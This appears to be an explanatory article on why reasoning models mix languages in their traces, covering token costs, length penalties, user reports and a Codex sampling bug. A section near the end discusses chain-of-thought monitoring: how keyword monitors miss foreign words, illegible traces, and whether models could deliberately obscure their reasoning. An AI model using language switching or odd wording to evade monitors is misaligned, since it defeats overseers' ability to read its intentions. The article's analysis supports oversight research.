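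The opposite happened on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's university entrance examination, where the model did better when the researchers allowed only Chinese. They noted that such problems would mostly appear in Chinese in the pretraining data, and that the model was better at them in Chinese than in English (87.7% against 84.3%). By this explanation, the model generally tended to switch into English, even where English was a disadvantage.

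Both results concern English in Chinese reasoning, so they do not show whether the Chinese in o1's displayed reasoning helped it answer English questions. The loss on MATH500 may also overstate the value of English because, as Li and colleagues acknowledged, hard constraints may themselves reduce performance. A model blocked from writing "undefined" must continue with a token to which it assigned a lower probability.

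Wang and colleagues found that confining three distilled versions of R1 to the script of the question barely reduced their accuracy. On Chinese puzzles, average accuracy was 66% without a constraint and 65% with Chinese characters only. On English puzzles, it was 83% without a constraint and 82% with the Latin alphabet only, so any Chinese the models would have used added very little to their accuracy. Forcing them to reason about English puzzles in Chinese characters reduced accuracy to 57%.

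For questions in other scripts, moving away from the language of the question helped a great deal. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 33% of Hindi puzzles without a constraint, 3% when limited to Hindi's script and 71% when limited to the Latin alphabet. The benefit came from reasoning in a language the model handled well. Allowing both the Latin alphabet and Chinese characters was generally no better than allowing the better of the two. The clearest exception was one model, which solved 81% of Arabic puzzles with Arabic and Chinese characters together but 45% with Chinese characters alone.

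Yong and colleagues used prompts and opening phrases, without banning any tokens, to make the 14-billion-parameter s1 model reason about the same problems in each of eleven languages. On English questions, it scored 96.8% when it reasoned in Chinese, the case that had puzzled o1's users, and 94.4% when it reasoned in English. The difference of 6 questions out of 250 is too small to show that Chinese is better. The result does show that a model can reason about easy mathematics in Chinese without losing accuracy, so a switch need not be a sign of failure. On Chinese questions, the model scored 89.2% when it reasoned in Chinese, 89.6% in English and 90.8% in Russian, which also gives no support for a special advantage for Chinese.

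Li and colleagues believed QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages strategically, not by accident, and tried to improve its switching. They trained a small network, called a probe, to read the model's internal activations and predict whether a switch at a given point would help or hurt. For training data, they compared final answers with and without each switch, including some switches they had forced. Of the 8,787 switches in the MATH500 training data, 81% made no difference to whether the answer was right. About 10% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9% did the reverse, a smaller margin than a deliberate strategy ought to produce.

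When the probe controlled the switching, accuracy rose by 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random test sets. Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 problems, so the gain there averaged less than one problem per set. The gain on AIME 2024 was 3.33 points, or one more correct answer out of 30.

The largest comparison so far, by Lin and Jurgens, suggests that frequent switching does not help. In their original traces, the frequency of switches had no significant effect on accuracy. They then analysed 80,532 responses that three models and their fine-tuned variants gave to questions in seven languages other than English. Responses with more frequent switches were slightly less likely to be correct. The odds of a correct response were about 1.5 times as high when the model reasoned mainly in English as when it reasoned mainly in the question's language.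 Responses that mixed languages were more likely to be correct when the foreign words had the right meaning and when the languages were more evenly balanced.

These are associations, so frequent switching may be either a cause or a symptom of a model's difficulty. A model struggling with a hard problem writes more, tries more approaches and, according to Wang and colleagues, mixes languages more. It also gets more answers wrong, whatever language it uses.

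## Whether Chinese takes fewer tokens

The token-saving explanation that commentators offered for o1 in January 2025 holds only if Chinese takes fewer tokens than English in that model and something in its training rewards shorter traces.

### How a tokenizer sets the price of a phrase

A tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens. To build one, developers usually start with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of writing, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent strings such as "the" become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several tokens.

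An English letter takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three. The Chinese character therefore starts as three tokens, and takes fewer only if the training text contains enough Chinese for the tokenizer to merge the character's bytes. The number of syllables doesn't affect the token count. The character for "cat" still takes three tokens in some tokenizers, according to *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding*.

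Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, built tokenizers whose training samples differed only in their shares of French and English text. With no French in the sample, French sentences took about 1.8 times as many tokens as their English translations. With 25% French, they took 1.17 times as many. With the most French-heavy sample, they took about a quarter fewer tokens than the English.

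A new OpenAI tokenizer similarly reduced the number of tokens Chinese takes. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages under the company's old and new tokenizers. The Chinese version fell from 34 tokens to 24, and the English one from 27 to 24. The Chinese greeting went from taking 26% more tokens than the English one to taking the same number, although its characters and syllables had not changed.

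OpenAI's o1 also used the new tokenizer, o200k. Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py*, a copy of part of OpenAI's published code, assigns o200k to every model whose name begins with "o1-".

### One reasoning step in two languages

A model might write "242 / 2 = 121, so 242 = 2 * 121" in English or "242 / 2 = 121，所以242 = 2 * 121" in Chinese. A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces by a fixed rule, then looks up the tokens. OpenAI's rule for its older tokenizer, which Glama reproduces from the company's code, separates digits from letters and groups at most three digits together. The rule in o200k treats digits the same way, so 242 is one token. Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token. In both o200k and Qwen's tokenizer, a space before a number is a separate token, while a space before a word or a sign is part of the token that follows.

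The counts below come from applying these rules by hand. The count for the Chinese connecting words is a range because the comma and 所以 could together take as few as one token or as many as one per character.

| Part of the step | OpenAI o200k | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "242 / 2 = 121" | 7 | 11 |
| "242 = 2 * 121" | 7 | 11 |
| Connecting words in English | 3 | 3 |
| Connecting words in Chinese | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
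| Whole step in English | 17 | 25 |
| Whole step in Chinese | 15 to 17 | 23 to 25 |

The formulas take the same number of tokens in both languages and make up most of the step, so Chinese saves at most two tokens. The one-syllable Chinese digits that Tiezhen Wang points to therefore save a model no tokens, even with Qwen's tokenizer, which uses one token per digit in either language.

### The price of ordinary text

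Two studies from 2026 compared token counts for ordinary text and its translations. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Serval used 1,997 sentences of news. The table gives the number of Chinese tokens for every English token, so a value below 1 means that the Chinese text takes fewer tokens.

| Tokenizer | Declaration | News |
|---|---|---|
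| OpenAI cl100k (2023) | 1.70 | not tested |
| OpenAI o200k (2024) | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 / Qwen3 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Google Gemma 3 | not tested | 1.09 |
| Claude, fifth generation | not tested | 1.15 |
| Mistral Tekken | not tested | 1.40 |

Differences of a few per cent mean little, because token counts also depend on the translation. Câmara ran two Portuguese translations of the declaration through the same tokenizer, and one took 1.22 times as many tokens as the English and the other 1.15 times.

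For o1, Chinese took 13% more tokens than English on one text and 26% more on the other, so training that rewarded short traces would have pushed the model towards English. The other languages that users and reporters mentioned took even more tokens. Hindi took 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens as English under o200k in the two studies, and the Persian version of OpenAI's greeting took 32 tokens to the English version's 24.

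DeepSeek's tokenizer encodes Chinese in 5% to 16% fewer tokens than English, while Qwen's uses roughly the same number for both. If saving tokens drove the switching, models from these two companies should often switch to Chinese when they reason about English questions. Li and colleagues found that they did so on at most 0.6% of English mathematics problems, excluding the DeepSeek base model, whose output rambled.

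### The case of "undefined"

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li and colleagues found one switch from Chinese into English that saves a token. The word "undefined", which QwQ-32B-Preview wrote in its Chinese reasoning, is one token, while its Chinese equivalents, 无意义 and 未定义, are two tokens each.

The saving may not be the reason for the switch. Li and colleagues pointed out that the English word is also more precise, since 无意义 can mean "meaningless" and 未定义 can suggest that a definition is still to come. There may also be a simpler cause that requires no preference for short text. The researchers ran the model at a temperature of zero, so it always took the highest-scoring token. If, to use invented figures, it gave "undefined" a probability of 40% and the first token of each Chinese term 30%, it would write the English word even though the Chinese terms had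 a combined probability of 60%.

### The length of whole traces

The total token count depends on how many tokens a given text takes in each language and on how long the model reasons, which may also vary by language. In *EfficientXLang*, the Microsoft researchers Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) measured this for DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and the largest Qwen3 model. They gave the models mathematics problems with English instructions to reason in one of eight languages, and collected 16 responses to each problem.

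Chinese traces were shorter than English ones in all three models. R1 averaged 3,816 tokens in English and 3,009 in Chinese, or 21% fewer. Qwen3 averaged 6,123 in English and 4,427 in Chinese, or 28% fewer. QwQ's traces were also 21% shorter in Chinese, but it reasoned in Chinese only 80% of the time when told to, so its figure is harder to interpret.

R1 did not use the fewest tokens in Chinese, however. It averaged 2,677 in Spanish and 2,140 in Korean, even though DeepSeek's tokenizer uses over 40% more tokens for Spanish text than for the same text in English, and 55% more for Korean. R1's Spanish traces must therefore have contained only about half as much material as its English ones. By the same calculation, its Chinese traces contained 6% to 17% less material than the English ones, and the fact that the same text takes fewer tokens in Chinese would account for between a quarter and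 three quarters of the reduction in tokens. The share is probably towards the low end, because formulas don't take fewer tokens in Chinese.

To check whether compact wording explained the savings, Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the non-English traces into English. The translations were still shorter than the original English traces. Their example is a Qwen3 response to a request to simplify √242. In English, the model found the answer, squared it to check, repeated the factorisation, tried dividing by 11 first and then confirmed the answer again. In Chinese, it factorised the number once and stopped. This kind of saving comes from checking less, which a model can also do in English.

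Less checking might lower accuracy on hard problems, and R1's results fit this. The table shows the share of correct answers among traces in the requested language. AMC 23, like AIME, is an American mathematics competition.

| Problem set | English tokens | Saving in Chinese | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,404 | 18% | 75% | 75% |
| AMC 23 | 3,571 | 14% | 97% | 96% |
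| AIME 2024 | 5,637 | 27% | 78% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 7,979 | 20% | 66% | 55% |

Counting tokens per correct answer reduces R1's saving from using Chinese. On AIME 2025, R1 used about 12,100 tokens per correct answer in English and 11,500 in Chinese, which lowers the saving from 20% to 5%. On AIME 2024, the saving falls from 27% to 19%. The researchers told R1 which language to use, so these results don't show whether it would switch on its own.

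Other comparisons are less favourable to Chinese. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 20,000 English reasoning traces and tested it on Chinese versions of MATH500 problems. The model solved 96.0% when it reasoned in English and 70.6% when it reasoned in Chinese. Training on English examples put Chinese at a disadvantage, but OpenAI and other American developers may well have trained their models on mostly English reasoning too.

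*Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* tested three models on 50 real software bugs, described in English or in Chinese. With Chinese descriptions, MiniMax-2.7 used 1.28 times as many prompt tokens as with English ones, GPT-5.4-mini 1.09 times and GLM-5 0.98 times. All three models fixed fewer bugs when the descriptions were in Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 36.0% to 26.1%, and it used about 50% more tokens per successful fix. With so few bugs, the differences in success could partly be chance. The token counts also include all the code that the models read while working, so they reflect how long each model worked as well as how many tokens Chinese text takes.

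In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, Claude used the fewest tokens in English. Languages that took more input tokens also tended to produce longer output. Thai questions took 2.71 times as many input tokens as English ones and led to 2.01 times as many output tokens.

Character counts can exaggerate how many tokens Chinese reasoning saves. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgements, reports that eight reasoning models wrote roughly a quarter as many characters when they reasoned in Chinese as in English. An informal count with GPT-4o's tokenizer found about 1.33 characters per token in Chinese and 4.75 in English. At those rates, the Chinese reasoning would use only about 11% fewer tokens.

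### What would reward a shorter trace

Even where Chinese takes fewer tokens, a reward for correct answers alone gives no extra reward for using fewer, so a preference for shorter wording must come from some other pressure.

A length limit is one way training could favor Chinese. If the limit were 4,096 tokens, an English trace of 4,500 would fail. At DeepSeek's lowest ratio of Chinese to English tokens, 0.84, a Chinese version would finish at 3,780 and could earn the reward. This helps only when a trace is close to the limit and mostly in Chinese, since a phrase of two or three characters saves almost no tokens.

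Developers can also penalise length directly. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes many versions, some of which adjust the penalty to the model's accuracy or set a token budget in the prompt. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used only a cutoff as the penalty and shortened outputs by over 70% without losing accuracy. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* suggests that its own 4,096-token limit, which came with a penalty, may have made its model more concise.

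*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) provides the best evidence that such a penalty can change a model's choice of words. The researchers used GRPO with a length penalty to train models on tasks that allowed two equally correct wordings, such as a clause with or without "that", and did not tell the models to be brief. At every penalty strength, the models learned to choose the shorter wording more than 98% of the time, unless the training also kept them close to the original model. A saving of one token was enough, because nothing else in the reward distinguished the two wordings.

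The same should hold for two words in different languages if the model knows both and either leads to the right answer. The penalty would then favour the word that takes fewer tokens, which would often be the English one. This would produce the switch to "undefined" in a Chinese trace, and it could produce Chinese words in an English trace under DeepSeek's tokenizer.

Saving tokens does not explain the language mixing reported by the French company Mistral well. *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model, describes a length penalty that takes effect as a response nears the cutoff. In preliminary experiments without language constraints, the outputs frequently mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral's Tekken tokenizer uses 40% more tokens for Chinese news text than for English, the highest ratio of the seven tokenizers that Serval measured. Assuming that the experiments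 used Tekken, the model mixed in Chinese even though it usually took more tokens. The report does not make clear whether the length penalty applied in those experiments, but without it the model had even less reason to save tokens.

Saving tokens therefore cannot explain the o1 behaviour that made the news. Chinese takes more tokens than English under o1's tokenizer, and OpenAI has not said whether it rewarded o1 for short traces. The explanation remains possible for individual words, and for models with a tokenizer like DeepSeek's whose developers penalise length. A developer could test it on such a model by training two copies, one with the penalty and one without, and counting the Chinese words in each copy's reasoning about English questions.

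## 2025 and 2026: reports from Gemini, later OpenAI models and others

People continued to report unexpected languages after January 2025, but the reports became harder to interpret. Many came from users of coding tools that run several companies' models, and these users often did not say which model had written the text. Google had also begun showing summaries instead of traces, as OpenAI did. The most informative new evidence about OpenAI's models came from Apollo Research, which had earlier tested o1 without seeing its reasoning.

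### Gemini and the Cursor editor

In a post titled *FEEDBACK* on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to switch from English to German or French in the middle of its output. The user lived in France but had set the operating system, code editor and terminal to English. The model had the highest entropy of those that Wang and colleagues compared. Its version number, 1219, refers to 19 December, so the post may be as old as the first ones about o1.

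The poster's location is a weak explanation. A model has a user's location only if the software puts it into the prompt, and a location in France would not explain the German. Another user replied that Gemini sometimes seemed to change language when it could not process a speaker's accent, citing its trouble with their own Swiss German accent. Accent doesn't matter when someone is typing in a code editor. It is also unclear whether the post used "output" to mean the reasoning or the answer.

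Several later reports come from the forum of Cursor, a code editor made by the American company Anysphere. Cursor sends requests to a model, often another company's, and can display the model's thinking above its answer, as a trace or a summary depending on the model. In *Cursor randomly changed to Mandarin(?) mid-task*, a user with a version of Cursor dated 7 April 2025 wrote that a task had suddenly switched to what looked like Mandarin. The user told the model to reply only in English, and it did. This is weak evidence that the instruction worked, because a model that rarely switches would probably have returned to English anyway.

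Another Cursor thread, *Gemini 2.5 Issues*, lists "Wrong Language" in its title alongside looping and bad performance. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said the issues should be resolved and asked users to report any further loops or "thoughts being displayed as normal text". If Gemini's thoughts were appearing in its replies, a foreign-language passage in a reply could have come from its reasoning trace. One user asked whether Google was really at fault, as someone had said earlier. That was a reasonable question, because Cursor's own software separates the thoughts from the answer.

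Two other users had the opposite complaint. In *Request for Multi-language Reasoning Support in Gemini*, a user had asked Gemini in Korean to show its reasoning in Korean, but the web interface still displayed it in English. In *The thinking process of the cursor cannot be displayed in Chinese*, a Chinese speaker reported the same problem in Cursor, and a reply explained that the model, not Cursor's settings, determined the language. These complaints fit the measurements from 2025, in which models often reasoned in English about questions in other languages. However, the Korean speaker may have been reading an English summary of a trace in some other language.

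### The odd English of o3 and the open gpt-oss models

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, became known for strange English in its reasoning. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong discussion from 2026, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Participants had seen similar vocabulary, including "marinade" and "illusions", in reasoning excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max published by the evaluation organisation METR.

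One participant suspected that outsiders were seeing only the strangest traces, perhaps one in a thousand. Another replied with counts from published studies. In o3's reasoning about graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. In tests of the model's honesty and obedience, "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens. The first participant agreed that the words were very common but maintained that the quoted passages were still selected. Likewise, screenshots of models switching into Chinese show only the most striking cases, and counts can show whether the habit is real.

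The participants also disagreed about the cause. One thought that o3's writing had drifted because nothing in training rewarded the model for writing like a person. Another, writing as one of the researchers behind the counts, reported that the endless repetition came mostly from safety training, which OpenAI had applied directly to the trace after the reinforcement learning. Before that stage the text was much less repetitive, but words had already begun to take on new meanings.

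A third participant, who had read traces from many companies, found none as strange as o3's and described those from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as much closer to ordinary English. The researcher objected that these models' developers may have trained the traces to be readable, in which case the traces are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself. The participant answered that nobody could ever test an explanation that relied on such hidden training.

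In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* states that both models provide their full chain of thought. OpenAI had printed several complete traces when it announced o1-preview, but gpt-oss was the first of its reasoning models to let outsiders produce full traces for their own prompts. OpenAI intended the traces for analysis and safety research by the people running the models. The developer Armin Ronacher, who used gpt-oss as his example of how a trace works, remarked that its reasoning "sounds really funny", but he was referring to its style and did not mention any foreign words.

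The gpt-oss models could also be used to examine the more common kind of mixing, in which a model reasons in English about a question in another language. In *Fine-tuning a Multilingual Reasoner with Hugging Face*, Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b so that a line in its instructions could set its reasoning language.

Anyone could also give gpt-oss a few hundred English questions and count the Chinese words in its traces. Users of o1 could have run this test only on summaries. The results for gpt-oss would not necessarily apply to o1, because OpenAI trained the two models separately.

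### Chinese reasoning in Cursor's Composer

In October 2025 Anysphere released its own coding model, Composer. According to TechSpot's *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value*, users noticed that it occasionally wrote in Chinese. *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* quotes a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who said "Cursor Composer has Chinese reasoning traces" and reported speculation that Anysphere had built it on a Chinese model.

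Chinese reasoning is poor evidence of where a model came from, though some users began to treat it as a clue. o1 also displayed Chinese, which users had treated as a puzzle about how models think, and nobody has shown that OpenAI built it on a Chinese model. Qwen's and DeepSeek's own reasoning models almost never switched into Chinese on the English mathematics problems that Li and colleagues set. A Chinese base model would therefore not be enough to explain frequent Chinese in Composer's traces, although Anysphere's own reinforcement learning might have increased it.

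The same newsletter reported that Composer used the same tokenizer as DeepSeek's models, which is a better clue to Composer's origin. A company that adapts an existing model normally keeps its tokenizer, because the weights depend on the vocabulary. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Willison noted that Anysphere did not appear willing to share details of the underlying model.

Cursor disclosed more about the successor, Composer 2. According to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, the Cursor developer Lee Robinson first acknowledged only that the model had started from an open-source base. He later named the base as Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He said about a quarter of the computing had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. This does not establish what the first Composer was built on or why it wrote Chinese.

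### A higher rate in GPT-5.3-Codex

Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) reports that Apollo often found non-English words in the model's reasoning. Apollo measured the share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, such as those used for Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Thai, and compared it with two earlier models. The last column of the table converts these shares into the average number of non-Latin tokens per 10,000 reasoning tokens.

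| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Average per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

Foreign words appeared in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning at about 34 times the rate in GPT-5's. Apollo reported that these words often made sense in context, though the surrounding reasoning was in English, as the Chinese words in DeepSeek's preview model had. The 2025 studies of open models had found this kind of switch to be very rare.

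The 0.55% figure doesn't show how often the model switched languages, because it misses languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as French and German, and can count a single foreign word as several tokens. Apollo also found that foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. A loop that repeats a sentence 20 times repeats any Chinese word in it 20 times, so a small number of bad traces could account for much of the 0.55%. The card does not include the share of traces that contained a foreign word or the languages involved. Apollo's sabotage tests were engineering tasks, and the rate may be different when people ask ordinary questions.

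The card does not explain the increase. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had guessed that OpenAI trained the later GPT-5 models on reasoning from o3, which would pass on o3's vocabulary. That would not easily explain the foreign words, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used very few of them. The increase probably came from something particular to GPT-5.3-Codex or to OpenAI's coding models. A figure for GPT-5.2-Codex, the direct predecessor, would help to show which, but the card compares GPT-5.3-Codex only with the general models.

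A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included a chapter on chain-of-thought evaluations but gave no figure for language mixing. The two cards therefore do not show whether the increase lasted.

### Users' reports from 2026

In *Getting issue in another language*, a Cursor user with a version built on 12 March 2026 reported that, whatever they typed, the editor reasoned in what seemed to be Chinese and then stopped without answering. The user did not name the model. Unlike o1's occasional switches, a switch on every message suggests a fault in the setup or in how the model was run.

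In an undated Cursor report, *Agent responds in Japanese when I ask questions in Chinese*, the assistant first replied correctly in Chinese and then changed to Japanese. The project and conversation contained no Japanese, and the user had set no rule about language. The switch was in the assistant's answers rather than in its thinking. Chinese and Japanese share many characters and may share tokens too, so a model could switch between them more easily than from English to Chinese.

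The other report, *Auto mode thinking output becomes mixed-language garbled text*, concerns the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. One line of the displayed thinking contained the Indonesian word for "part", the Chinese words for "teacup" and "mother", the end of a Russian word and the English word "volcanoes". The line was unrelated to the user's request. If a fault scrambles a model's scores or the temperature is far too high, thousands of unrelated tokens receive similar probabilities and the software draws text like this. Such a line should not count as reasoning in Chinese.

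On 3 June 2026, qingdong_deng (2026) complained on Google's forum that simplified Chinese had appeared in a Russian interface and blamed Gemini 3.1 Pro for failing to tell the languages apart. The complaint was partly in Chinese, so the Chinese in the interface may have been untranslated text from the user's own material. The user described a fault in the output and did not mention the model's reasoning. The forum also listed an older topic, "Chinese characters appears", last active in June 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

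In August 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started a thread on the company's developer forum titled *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*. According to the user, Codex completed its scheduled tasks and wrote normal progress reports, but some reports continued with what looked like internal scheduling data, followed by unrelated Chinese such as 天天彩票 (roughly "daily lottery"). This text was in the output that users see, so the thread is not evidence about the language of Codex's hidden trace.

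One person replied that the problem was common in current models and also affected Gemini and other vendors' models, but gave no examples. They suggested that the scheduling data was probably invented too, and recommended regenerating the response, shortening the conversation history or changing the model. They suspected that the problem became more likely after the software had condensed a long history several times, and called this an "armchair hypothesis". Judging by its wording, the reply did not come from OpenAI staff.

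The lottery phrases also differ from the Chinese in DeepSeek's preview and GPT-5.3-Codex, where the words often fit the meaning of the sentence. Gambling advertisements are common in Chinese web spam, so these phrases may come from pretraining text. A phrase that occurs often enough in the text used to build a tokenizer can become a single token, and the model would then output the whole phrase if it sampled that token by chance.

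### How the reports compare with January 2025

The table lists the reports in which a user or commentator named the language. "Thinking" means whatever the product displayed as the model's reasoning, which may have been a summary.

| Product and date | Expected language | Language that appeared | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, from December 2024 | English | German or French | Output, otherwise unspecified |
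| Cursor, April 2025 | English | Apparently Mandarin | Unclear |
| Composer, October 2025 | Not stated | Chinese | Thinking |
| Cursor, from March 2026 | English | Apparently Chinese | Thinking |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, June 2026 | Russian | Chinese | Output |
| Codex, August 2026 | Apparently English | Chinese | Output |
| Cursor, undated | Chinese | Japanese | Answers |
| Gemini, undated | Korean | English | Thinking |
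| Cursor, late 2025 or after | Chinese | English | Thinking |

Chinese was still the most common unexpected language, appearing in five of the nine cases. But only the Composer and March 2026 cases resemble the posts about o1, and the March 2026 case looks like a fault. In January 2025 many people described the same behaviour in one model, whereas the later reports describe at least four different problems, including stray text after an answer and replies in the wrong language.

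Nine reports are too few to show how often models use each language. Models often reason in English about questions in other languages, so most of the reports would complain about English if they reflected what models do, but only two of the nine do. As in January 2025, Chinese characters stand out to English speakers, who are therefore more likely to post about them.

The number of posts also depends on how many people use a model. Suppose one model has 100 million conversations and shows Chinese in 1 of every 10,000, while another has 1 million conversations and shows it in 1 of every 100. Users of each model would have 10,000 chances to take a screenshot, although the second model switches a hundred times as often.

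It is unclear whether language switching has become rarer, because nobody outside OpenAI measured it in o1. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, have rewarded their models for keeping to one language. But Apollo's figures for OpenAI's models rise steeply between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The number of complaints about ChatGPT cannot settle the question, because users see only summaries of the reasoning. Even at GPT-5's low rate, a 10,000-token trace would contain an average of one or two non-Latin tokens, which users would normally not see.

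### What switching means for people who read traces

Safety researchers read traces because a model may write down a plan or a shortcut that its answer does not reveal. OpenAI uses the word "monitorability" for how well a monitor can infer safety-relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its trace. In the GPT-5.4 tests, the monitor was another model, GPT-5 Thinking, which did substantially better with the trace than with only actions and answers.

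Chinese words are a modest obstacle to monitoring. A multilingual model used as a monitor can read them, and a person can have them translated. A simple search for English words would miss them, since "sabotage" does not match 破坏. Translation can also lose precision, especially when a word has several meanings. But when the foreign word replaces an English one, as Apollo often found in GPT-5.3-Codex, the rest of the sentence helps make its meaning clear.

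The odd wording in o3's traces is harder to interpret. "Marinade" and "overshadow" are English words, so there is nothing to translate, and their dictionary meanings don't fit. Researchers have to compare a word's uses across many traces to find out what it means there, if anything.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote illegible traces that mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then returned to coherent answers. Claude models were notably more legible. A participant in the LessWrong discussion quoted the study's illegibility scores, which were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. The same participant doubted the result for R1 because its traces had almost always seemed readable to them, and others had blamed the illegible text on the services that ran the models. A single legibility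 score cannot show how much of the difficulty would disappear if someone translated the Chinese.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.4 Thinking could change how it wrote its trace when instructed to, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the traces were 10,000 characters long, the model succeeded only 0.3% of the time. This makes it unlikely that a model would deliberately use Chinese to hide its intentions, though reinforcement learning could still give it a habit of switching unintentionally.

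In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues argue that users may find a reasoning trace useful for oversight only if it is in their own language. They found that even the most advanced models often reverted to English or produced fragmented reasoning in other languages, and that controlling the language of the trace made the answers less accurate.

Developers can train the trace to be readable, but this makes it harder to interpret, because the model might learn to write what its judges like to read. The researcher in the LessWrong discussion argued that a sudden change to tidy, polite English should make outsiders suspect that a company had trained the trace this way. A language consistency reward is much narrower, since it measures only which language the words belong to. It would not change o3's vocabulary, because a trace full of "disclaim" and "illusions" is entirely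 in English and would earn the full reward.

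## Autumn 2025 to 2026: switches whose cause was found

Users who reported foreign text in 2025 and 2026 could rarely find out where it came from, but the companies that ran the models could, because they had the logs, the serving software and the training data. OpenAI published one such finding and Anthropic two. All three concern text that users would see in the model's replies.

### A sampling bug in Codex

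OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a new model for its coding agent Codex, on 15 September 2025. After that, more and more users complained that Codex had become worse. In the last week of October, the company assigned a group of engineers to propose possible causes and test them one by one. Tibo (2025) reported the results on behalf of the Codex team on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

Most of the findings had nothing to do with language. The team had improved the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the hardware it ran on. They found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and stopped using it. They also found that Codex became less accurate each time it condensed a long conversation to free up space. In August 2026 someone on OpenAI's forum guessed that repeated condensing made stray Chinese text more likely.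 The 2025 result supports that guess only a little, because the team had tested accuracy and not the language of the output.

One of the smaller faults the team found was a subtle bug in Codex's constrained sampling, a form of constrained decoding that keeps output in a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model was trained on. The team later confirmed that it could account for reports of the model switching languages mid-sentence in its final answer.

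In Tibo's example, Codex was explaining in English what one function in a user's program was for. It concluded that the function only loaded demonstration data and that nothing in the live product depended on it. It then switched to Korean at the start of the next sentence, which begins with 제거하면 ("if you remove it") and explains which command the program should call instead. The Korean follows logically from the English and gives correct advice about the code.

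The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The share of answers in the wrong language was probably much lower, because a session can contain many answers and not every affected session necessarily included a switch.

OpenAI did not publish the evidence that linked the bug to the switches. The most convincing evidence would have been a count of foreign text before and after the fix, but the team wrote its report while the fix was still rolling out, and promised that it would reach all users within a couple of days. OpenAI also did not explain why the model switched to Korean or say whether other languages were as common.

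### How an unfamiliar sequence can change the language

OpenAI did not describe the faulty sequences, so this example is invented. Suppose the model's tokenizer always turns a closing quotation mark followed by a comma into a single token. That token would appear millions of times in training, and the pair would almost never appear as two separate tokens.

Suppose that, because of a bug, the constraint software permits only one character at this point. The model then has to write the quotation mark and the comma as separate tokens. The text looks the same, so neither the user nor an engineer reading the answer would notice. But training hardly covered this sequence of tokens, which makes it what engineers call out-of-distribution input.

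Training raises the score of the right next token in contexts that occur in the training text. The scores in other contexts depend on how well the model generalises. Often it generalises well enough. For example, the Codex team also found two extra newline characters in the text that describes the available tools to the model, and concluded that they did no harm. When the model generalises poorly, the right token loses much of its lead over the others.

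The table shows how this affects the choice between two candidates for the next word, the English "If" and the Korean 제거. The scores are invented, the temperature is 1, and the calculation ignores all other tokens.

| Text so far | Score of "If" | Score of 제거 | Chance of 제거 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tokens | 10 | 3 | 0.09% |
| The same text in unfamiliar tokens | 6 | 3 | 4.7% |

The Korean word's score is 3 in both rows. The word becomes about 50 times as likely only because the English word's score has dropped, and the formula turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities. Unrelated words become more likely for the same reason. But a Korean word with the right meaning probably starts with a higher score than an unrelated English word, which would explain why the Codex answer changed language and still made sense.

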